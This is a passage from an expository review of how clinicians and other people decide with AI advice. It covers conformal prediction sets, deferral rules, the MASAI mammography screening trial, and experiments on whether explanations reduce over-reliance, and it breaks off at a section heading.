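s = 1 − p(true label)

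If the model gave the true label a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. The software then sorts the scores. For n cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10 percent, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. For a new film, the set contains every label whose score (1 minus its probability) is at most q.

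If q is 0.75, a label needs a probability of at least 0.25 to be shown. When the model gives pneumothorax 0.55, skin fold 0.30 and emphysema 0.15, the radiologist sees "pneumothorax or skin fold". On a clearer film, where pneumothorax gets 0.91, she sees only "pneumothorax".

If the new film comes from the same source as the 99 calibration films, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked. In 90 of those places the score is no higher than q, so the set contains the true label at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces long sets.

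The 90 percent is an average over all the films that arrive. Suppose that, of 1,000 films, 900 come from the department's own X-ray room and 100 are taken at the bedside. If the label sets contain the right label for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, the total is 900 and the guarantee holds, although the sets miss the right label on more than half of the bedside films. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each length of set, so sets with a single label may be wrong more than 10 percent of the time if the long sets almost never are. The 90 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular threshold typically varies by about 3 points around 90.

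A developer can calculate a separate threshold for each patient group or type of image, if there are enough cases. At a 10 percent error rate, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases has no usable threshold, so the software has to output every label. Separate thresholds don't help at a hospital whose films differ from all the calibration films, because the counting argument no longer applies.

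### People deciding with prediction sets

The length of a conformal set shows the user how unsure the model is. In a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024) found that people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. GPT-4's list of five candidates, which radiologists followed too readily when its first entry was wrong, also had a fixed size.

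The benefit of conformal sets over a single label is less clear. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with the model's top prediction and with a fixed number of top predictions. On easy images, people with conformal sets did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. Conformal sets gave some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were short.

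Accuracy also depends on whether people are free to reject the system's suggestions. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) reports that, in an experiment with 2,751 people, participants were more accurate when they had to choose a label from the system's set than when they could go outside it. The restriction stops people from overruling a set that contains the right label, but it guarantees an error whenever that label is missing. Few hospitals would therefore accept it for a radiologist who can see a collapsed lung that the set omits.

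Prediction sets can be calibrated separately for each group so that they contain the right label equally often in every group. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that this increased the differences between groups in how much people's decisions improved. To reach the same rate for a group on which the model is weak, the software has to output longer sets, which help people less. The researchers suggest making the sets equally long across groups instead.

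### Which cases to hand over

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. With a threshold of 0.8, the model in the first example answers for 60 of the 100 images, and its error rate falls from 28 to 20 percent. Raising the threshold usually reduces both the number of answers and the error rate among them.

The result of selective prediction depends only on the model, but deferral passes the cases the model doesn't answer to a person, so its result also depends on how that person handles them. The next table compares two hypothetical experts who each split the same 100 images with the model. The model alone gets 72 right.

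| | Right on the 60 confident images | Right on the 40 doubtful images | Team score if she takes the doubtful 40 | Team score if she takes the confident 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 55% | 70 | 78 |
| Expert B | 75% | 85% | 82 | 69 |

Expert B should take the images the model is unsure about. If expert A takes them, the team does worse than the model alone. Perhaps those images are blurred films that nobody reads well, while the images the model is confident about include many that show chest drains, which mislead the model but not expert A.

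If m(x) is the chance that the model is right about case x, and h(x) is the chance that the person is, the best rule is to hand over the case when

h(x) − m(x) > c

where c is the cost of her time on the same scale. A confidence threshold uses only m(x). Learned deferral estimates both sides from past cases that people and the model have each judged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, do it by giving a classifier one additional output, "defer", and training it on the expert's past answers as well as the correct ones.

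The difficulty is that h(x) changes when staff leave, and a radiologist who used to read every film may read differently once she receives only the ones the machine passes on. A rule fitted to her earlier decisions can't account for that, and it also assumes she will have time for every case it sends her.

### One reader or two for a mammogram

Breast screening suits deferral because nearly all the images are normal. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, this requires each radiologist to read hundreds of images a week, at a time when radiologists are scarce.

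The Swedish MASAI trial used a risk score to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read every examination, and a second also read those scored 10. Second readings therefore went to the examinations with the highest estimated cancer risk, which were not necessarily those where the software's assessment was most uncertain.

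*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an interim analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women, in which screening with AI detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .052). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the difference was significant in the full trial and that radiologists did 44.2 percent less reading with AI.

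Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is only part of the aim. The primary outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published this result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

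| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, citing 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The trial supports the weaker claim that Gommers and colleagues had set out to test, that the rate with AI was not more than 20 percent higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be lower or somewhat higher than the rate without it.

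The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = .031), and roughly two thirds of it reflects additional detection at screening rather than fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. If the interval rate had stayed at the standard group's 1.76, finding 6.4 cancers at screening would still have given a sensitivity of about 78 percent.

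The trial can't separate the effects of the routing and the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. A hospital that copied only the routing rule might not get the same result.

The threshold is also specific to one version of the software, which in MASAI was version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, while version 2.1 gave 93.5 percent of them that score. Under MASAI's rule, updating to version 2.1 would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads. Both versions gave more than half of the interval cancers a score of 9 or lower.

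### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Other proposals let the software dismiss some mammograms without a radiologist reading them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. Sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. Developers usually choose the risk threshold after training, by weighing saved reading against missed cancers. *TRUST* (2026) instead builds the criterion for dismissal into the training.

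*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models systems in which software clears a woman if her score is below one threshold and recalls her if it is above a second, higher one. It finds that these systems can outperform the radiologist even when the software is no more accurate than the radiologist. When the software is much more accurate, combining the two may still do worse than using the software alone.

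A very high or very low risk score can still be unreliable, so a Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom added a measure of uncertainty. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the study. The software decided alone when uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. The team measured uncertainty as the entropy of the cancer probability for the most suspicious region, which is highest when that probability is near one half. They chose the thresholds using half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half.

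The software was certain about 38 percent of the examinations. Its AUC was 0.96 on those and 0.87 on the rest. Cancer detection would have been 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recalls would have been 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The software would have wrongly cleared one woman in whom screening had found cancer, and its score for her counted as certain. One of the two original radiologists had also read her mammogram as normal.

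Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain scores. Dense tissue also hides tumours from radiologists, so these women's mammograms may be like expert A's blurred films. The model passes them to someone who also finds them hard to read. The software would also have made 19 percent of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a health-care publication, that the numbers would probably differ in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each examination.

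Kim, Bahl and colleagues, from Harvard Medical School and elsewhere, instead left every decision to the radiologist and told her when to rely on the software. Their system, presented at the society's conference in late 2026, has three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative, and uncertain, where it suggests that radiologists use their own judgement. In the conference results, as reported by Hall (2026) in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, mean sensitivity was 95 percent (93 in the article's own summary), compared with 73.3 percent with standard AI and 61.7 percent without AI. The negative predictive value, the share of negative readings that were right, was 94.6 percent with the three-zone system, 71.1 percent with standard AI and 66.4 percent without AI.

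Those last figures show that the test was far from ordinary screening. When radiologists worked alone, a third of the mammograms they read as negative came from women with cancer. That share is tiny in a screening programme, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. Cancers probably made up around half of the test cases, and readers who expect cancer that often may respond differently to a warning or a reassurance. The overall AUC did not improve significantly, so some of the extra sensitivity may have come from radiologists calling more mammograms suspicious rather than distinguishing cancers from healthy cases better. Specificity did not drop significantly, but a small study could miss a real drop, and Bahl called for larger studies.

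## What explanations do to understanding and reliance

A radiologist who sees a heatmap, a written rationale or a confidence score may understand the software better, follow its advice more often or make better decisions. Each of these can happen without the others, so researchers' conclusions about explanations depend on which effect they measured.

### Measuring the effect

Forward simulation tests people's understanding of a model. They practise on examples that include the model's answers, then predict its outputs for new inputs that come with explanations but no answers. Someone can do this well and still make poor decisions. A radiologist who has learned that the software reports a pneumothorax whenever a film shows a chest drain could predict many of its outputs, but that wouldn't help her find a small pneumothorax on a film without a drain.

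Team accuracy measures the decisions themselves. If the advice is right at rate R, and the person is right at rate a when the advice is right and at rate b when it is wrong, then

team accuracy = R × a + (1 − R) × b

When R is high, b hardly affects the total. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged product reviews with a model's help, and R was 0.84. At that value, an explanation that raised b by 5 points would add only 0.8 points to team accuracy, and a one-point fall in a would cancel the gain. To show whether people catch errors, a study therefore has to report a and b separately.

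Agreement with the machine combines the two, so it could rise while accuracy fell in the invented example of the persuasive explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 points compared with the model's advice alone, and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, so they probably just made people follow the model more often. Following the model more often improves accuracy when the model is far better than its users. In two earlier studies of this task that Bansal and colleagues tabulate, people alone were right 51 and 55 percent of the time, while the models were right 87 and 86 percent of the time.

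People can report in questionnaires how much they trust a system, how well they understand it or how useful they find it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an experiment with photographs of meals in which people who reported more trust followed more of the wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but not significantly more of the right ones. A developer who used trust ratings to choose between designs could therefore pick the one whose users follow more wrong suggestions.

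Even separate rates for right and wrong advice have a weakness. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates it with two identical loan applications on which the machine gives the same advice. One borrower later repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the advice is appropriate in one case and over-reliance in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person followed the machine when she could expect it to do better than she would. This is a fairer way to judge an individual decision, but it requires an estimate of how well she and the machine would each do on that kind of case.

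### How accurate must a highlight be?

Developers routinely compare heatmaps on computational tests of faithfulness, assuming that a higher score helps the user. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using highlights whose accuracy they controlled.

Each generated curve had 200 points that wandered up and down at random, with a peak or valley 30 points long added at a random place. A simulated model put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The random part of each curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so it was hard to tell which one had been added without the highlight. The highlight showed people where to look but not which class to choose, so they had to work out that the direction of the curve at that place decided the class.

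Baer and colleagues recruited 200 participants online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The highlights they saw overlapped the true region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group, and the rest of each highlight fell on the neighbouring stretch of curve. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the model's class for 20 more without feedback.

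| Overlap of highlight and true region | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of predictions right (chance is 50%) | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| People who could name the rule | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

The falls of 14.6 points at 70 percent and 16.5 points at 55 percent were both significant. At 85 percent, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with perfect highlights, but the result was inconclusive. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so a moderately inaccurate highlight might reduce accuracy substantially or not at all.

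Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 percent overlap, partly because accuracy did not fall meaningfully further between 70 and 55 percent. The lack of a further fall is weak evidence, because accuracy at 70 percent was already within 5 points of guessing and had almost no room to drop. Participants also practised with the same kind of inaccurate highlights that they saw in the test, so the experiment can't show how someone who already knew the rule would cope with a slightly inaccurate highlight.

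Even among the 51 people shown perfect highlights, only 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the test curves correctly, and many others stayed near chance. Twelve of those 23 could name the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. The 11 who couldn't name the rule may have learned to use the highlights without understanding the model, or they may have been unable to put an unfamiliar pattern into words.

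Participants' own ratings were a poor indicator of failure. Among those whose highlights had 55 percent overlap, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those with perfect highlights. The correlation between the ratings and prediction accuracy was weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43) with perfect highlights and mostly near zero in the other groups.

### What the curves leave out

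Baer and colleagues used meaningless artificial curves so that people would have to depend on the highlight. People can often interpret a photograph without any explanation. For example, someone who recognises the dog in a picture can guess that the model will output "dog", wherever the heatmap is.

But experts who check images can draw on their own knowledge. A radiologist might ignore a patch that lies slightly to one side of the lung edge, because she can see the edge herself. Or she might see the edge near the patch and wrongly assume that the model used it. The experiment tested neither possibility. The simulated model was also always right and always used the feature that defined the class. The experiment therefore couldn't include a highlight that accurately showed what the model used but was misleading about the task, such as a map that correctly shows a model relying on a chest drain.

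Earlier studies used images. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that attribution maps were no more helpful to people classifying photographs than the nearest training images. In telling dog breeds apart, human-model teams with maps did worse than the model alone. The maps' scores on automatic tests correlated poorly with team accuracy. Baer and colleagues point out that participants often succeeded even when the map highlighted the wrong place, presumably because they could recognise the object.

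In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used forward simulation with 1,150 people and found that the usefulness of each map method varied widely across three scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues, these results showed no clear link between a map's faithfulness score and people's ability to predict the model, and on some datasets the link was negative. But some maps looked more cluttered than others, which could have hidden a benefit of faithfulness.

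*HIVE* (2021) reports tests of heatmaps and prototype explanations on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations increased trust even in wrong predictions, and people could not use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the prototype tests hid the match scores that such a model uses to choose a label. The prototypes may therefore have done worse than they would have with the scores shown. The 2023 paper also criticises the questionnaire for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales.

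### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could help a person and a model working together do better than either alone. In the studies they reviewed, explanations had raised accuracy only where the model alone was more accurate than the team, so people could improve just by following the model more often. They therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test.

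Everyone who received advice also saw the model's confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short argument written by a person for the law questions. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw highlights for the chosen answer were right 88 percent of the time. No explanation led to significantly higher accuracy than confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

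On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This happened even though participants learned after every review whether they had been right and could not earn the top bonuses by simply following the model.

The book reviews were an exception, since explaining the chosen answer improved accuracy by 5 percent when the model was wrong. Most people working alone could correctly judge the reviews that the model got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed these obvious errors learned to rely on the model less. The effect of an explanation may therefore depend on whether users would spot the model's mistakes anyway.

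### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see reliance as a choice about effort. One simple way to write that choice is to let w be the chance that the advice is wrong, v the value of a right answer and k the effort of checking, on the same scale as v. If a check always leads to the right answer, it is worth making when

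w × v > k

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall when the exit was wrong.

The first experiment had 340 participants. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 cells), people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the path than when they saw only the answer. On small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference. People who got the path as a written list of turns ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong answers than people who got it as a coloured line, which is quicker to follow.

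A later experiment varied v, the amount at stake for each maze. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the stake was 50 cents than when it was one cent. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, a check is worth 10 cents at the higher stake and 0.2 cents at the lower one. In another version, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in that version, but only 15 people saw it.

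These results show that explanations don't always make people agree with the machine, since the written directions didn't increase over-reliance compared with the answer alone. But the effort account doesn't fully explain the beer review results. The highlights saved little effort, because readers still had to go through the whole review to check the model's answer. Reliance should therefore have stayed the same, but people accepted more wrong answers. Something besides effort must have influenced them, most likely that highlighted praise is persuasive in a way that a list of turns isn't.

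The mazes also made errors easier to spot than most real explanations do, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, such as a path crossing a wall. A heatmap shows no comparable fault when a model mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a lung.

### When an explanation lets a person verify the answer

Fok and Weld take a stricter view. They argue that an explanation can help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, finding out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match may take very long, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring.

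On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. In the earlier case, a mark on the lung edge helps the radiologist although the model used the drain. A faithful mark on the drain could even do harm if it led her to reject a correct diagnosis that the model had reached for the wrong reason.

Fok and Weld classify 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the model's answers. In the five where they did, the person and model together always did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the model's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. A stronger test would have outside judges classify them without knowing the results.

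The maze results show that being able to verify an answer in principle isn't enough to reduce over-reliance, since the written directions contained the same path as the coloured line and didn't reduce it. Fok and Weld accept that verification comes in degrees and that the effort it takes matters, so their account is close to that of Vasconcelos and colleagues. The main difference is that Vasconcelos and colleagues also consider the reward for being right.

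Guo and colleagues dispute that verification is necessary. An explanation can help without containing direct information about the answer, by leading a person to use her own information better. For example, if a heatmap lies entirely on the chest drain, the radiologist can't tell from it whether the lung has collapsed, but she has a reason to disregard the score and look harder. This is a sound objection to making verification a strict requirement, but it doesn't show that such explanations often help in practice. The random heatmaps also don't contradict Fok and Weld, whose claim is about teams that do better than the model alone.

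### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues changed the procedure and kept the explanation the same. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how much each would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

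Some people saw all this at once. Buçinca and colleagues gave the others one of three designs meant to make them think first. These people made a choice before seeing the advice and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No advice | Advice and explanation at once | Designs that make people think |
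|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance, but when the advice was wrong, people given no advice still did far better than either group that received it. The designs also didn't raise overall accuracy significantly. A quarter of the advice was wrong, and the figures imply that on meals with good advice, people were right about 67 percent of the time when they had to think first and about 72 percent when they saw everything at once. Those who had to think first caught more errors but seem to have followed less of the good advice.

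The three designs, including deciding first, did not differ significantly from one another. They also didn't help everyone equally. When the advice was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got the whole task right (both the ingredient and the best replacement) 11 percent of the time with these designs, compared with 2 percent when they saw everything at once. For everyone else, the increase from 3 to 6 percent was not significant.

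The meals are a difficult case for Fok and Weld, because an explanation that makes an error visible is little help to someone who has already accepted the answer. Anyone could compare the list of recognised ingredients with the photograph and notice that the rice was missing. Yet people who saw the list straight away were right on only 8 percent of the meals with wrong advice. They also needed to know that rice is high in carbohydrate, but many must have known this and not used it, since people without advice found the right ingredient on about half of these meals.

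More thinking time is of limited use if the explanation offers nothing to check. In the Kannada numeral experiment, better examples helped people catch misreadings without anyone forcing them to look. In the radiology trial, by contrast, longer rationales were mainly associated with more agreement when GPT-4 was right. The radiologists could check the findings against the case, but correct findings can still leave the diagnosis unsettled.

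### Calculating how much an explanation could help

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments on people working with AI. Roughly half of the experiments included explanations, which did not significantly improve decisions, according to Guo and colleagues. The average effect could be near zero because explanations rarely matter, or because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. The results on mazes and beer reviews make the second possibility plausible.

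Guo and colleagues propose estimating the possible gain on a task before testing an explanation on it. The method needs past cases with known outcomes and a score for each combination of decision and outcome. In their main example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy. Doing a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing one scores 0.5 either way.

The calculation imagines an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each kind of case turns out each way and always takes the action with the best expected score. It then compares three averages:

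- V₀, her score when she knows only how common the disease is
- Vₓ, her score when she has all the information about each patient
- Vₕ, her score when she knows only what real physicians decided without the explanation

Vₓ is the most that anyone with the same information can achieve. If Vₓ − V₀ is small, the details of individual cases hardly matter to the decision, so an explanation can improve little. Vₓ − Vₕ measures the useful information that the physicians' own decisions did not capture.

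Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 patients have the disease. Biopsying everyone would score 0.30 on average and biopsying no one would score 0.50, so V₀ is 0.50. The full information divides the patients into a group of 40, of whom 26 are sick, and a group of 60, of whom 4 are sick. The ideal decision-maker biopsies the group of 40, so Vₓ is (26 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.56. Physicians working without the explanation biopsied 30 patients, 18 of them sick, so Vₕ is (18 + 70 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.53. An explanation could therefore add at most 0.03. If a trial found a gain of 0.01, reporting it as a third of the possible improvement would be more informative than calling it small.

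The ceiling is calculated without the explanation, because software derives the explanation from the case and the prediction, which the ideal decision-maker already has. An explanation can help real people only because they don't use all the information in front of them. If they know something that the data leave out, such as how the patient looked in the examination room, the calculation must also include their decisions.

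For a set of chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated that Vₓ − V₀ was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. Four kinds of explanation, including LIME, SHAP and similar X-rays, added little information to the unaided decisions. But those decisions came from a rule applied to written radiology reports, and no clinician made them for the study. To avoid overfitting, the method also groups images and treats each group as one kind of case, so the ceiling depends partly on the grouping.

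By this method, the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' data contained almost no information beyond people's unaided decisions, except for the highlights that supported the model's chosen answer on book reviews. Guo and colleagues argue that the method would have predicted the disappointing results. They already knew those results, so a forecast published before an experiment would be more convincing. The method also estimates an upper limit on the benefit of explanations, so it can't predict harm. On beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both answers lowered accuracy by 2 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 3.

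## Clinicians reading scans with AI advice

Most participants in those experiments judged reviews, meals or mazes, and few had special training for the task. Radiologists, by contrast, have read thousands of films. In experiments with clinicians, expertise often reduces the effect of wrong advice but does not reliably remove it.

### Marked regions or a typical case

In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University ran a randomised online experiment with 220 physicians in the United States, and it published the results in 2024. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Most were early in their careers, with 166 still residents and a median of three years in practice.

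Each physician diagnosed eight chest radiographs, each with a short clinical history. After looking at the radiograph, the physician saw advice presented as coming from "ChestAId", a deep-learning tool about as good as an expert. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice in advance. For each physician, it was right on six radiographs and wrong on two, chosen at random. The physician could accept, edit or reject it.

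One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the other saw the film next to a typical example of that diagnosis. Three radiologists, not a model, drew the boxes and chose the examples, so the experiment tests how physicians respond to an explanation, not whether the explanation accurately reflects a model's reasoning.

| | Marked regions | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
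| Diagnoses right when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Diagnoses right when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Mean time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Mean time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The 7.5-point advantage on correct advice was statistically significant (adjusted p < .001), but the 2.5-point disadvantage on wrong advice was not (p = .39). Much of the advantage came from two films. With marked regions, correct diagnoses rose from 46 to 64 percent for a rib fracture and from 80 to 97 percent for a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest). A typical example of a rib fracture shows what a fracture looks like but doesn't show the clinician where to look on this patient's film.

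If the advice is right at rate R, marked regions give the higher average accuracy when

7.5 × R > 2.5 × (1 − R)

which means whenever R is above 0.25. In the experiment R was about 0.75, which gives averages of 75.5 and 70.5 percent. The 2.5 is uncertain, because only 429 of the 1,735 readings came with wrong advice. Treating those readings as independent gives a 95 percent interval from about 11 points worse with marked regions to 6 points better. At 11 points worse, the break-even rate would be about 59 percent, which a tool good enough to sell should still exceed.

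High average accuracy can hide a safety problem. Two of the eight films showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Physicians diagnosed it in 297 of 313 readings when the advised diagnosis was correct, but in only 26 of 115 when the advised diagnosis was pneumonia. At those rates, if the advice were right 95 percent of the time, physicians would diagnose 91 percent of collapsed lungs on average but miss more than three quarters of those the machine had missed. If the machine's errors were mainly in patients without a chest drain, the physicians' errors would be too.

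The experiment had no group without advice, so some of those physicians might have missed the pneumothorax anyway. It also had no group with unexplained advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, had already reported that explained advice helped physicians who were not radiologists, but again when the advice was correct.

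### Agreeing quickly

The Johns Hopkins team suspected that marked regions made physicians agree sooner and check less. It measured this with what it called simple trust, roughly

simple trust = agreement with the advice / seconds spent on it

where disagreement counts as negative. Quick acceptance gives a large positive value, quick rejection a large negative one, and long deliberation a value near zero. Simple trust was higher with marked regions than with typical cases (adjusted p = .048), even when the team analysed only the wrong advice (p = .03).

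The team also calls this "reliance without verification", but the measure does not establish that physicians failed to verify the advice. A physician who looks at a box, sees the fracture and accepts the advice within ten seconds has verified it, but scores as high as one who accepts it without checking. Quick verification is a harder explanation to defend for the result on wrong advice, since a proper check should have led physicians to reject it. But if marked regions had greatly reduced checking, accuracy on wrong advice should have been clearly lower with them. It was lower on four of the eight films and higher on the other four.

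Physicians seemed unaware of the effect, since the type of explanation did not significantly change how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study by Nagendran and others that found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. A hospital therefore can't rely on its staff to report that an explanation is swaying them.

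ChestAId displayed a random confidence score between 65 and 94 percent. When the advice was correct, physicians who weren't radiologists did better with marked regions than with comparison images only if the score was 80 or higher, while radiologists did so only if it was below 80. The team suggests that high-confidence advice with a precisely marked region sways non-radiologists, while radiologists are especially sceptical of low-confidence advice that comes only with a comparison image. But the team had also drawn less precise boxes and chosen less typical examples for the low scores, so these differences may have contributed to the effect as much as the scores did.

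### Experience and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the clearest test of the role of experience, a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

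| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced readers | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced readers | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The figures compare readers' results with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the readers would have done unaided. A real product may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and rarer errors could be harder to catch because readers would have less reason to stay alert.

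In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI marks, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The result for very experienced readers is the best evidence that expertise can protect fully against this bias, but thirty readings per group probably means only three readers in each. Experts may also find a false mark easier to dismiss than a false all-clear, because the mark shows where to look.

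The errors in these experiments followed no pattern that a reader could learn. In the randomised study of 457 clinicians mentioned at the start, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) instead tested a model with a systematic bias. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from the model's errors, although in principle explanations should help most with this kind of error, because a map that kept highlighting something irrelevant would reveal the bias. A clinician can benefit from such a map only if she knows that the highlighted area is irrelevant and realises that she should discount the model's answer.

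### Which radiologists benefit

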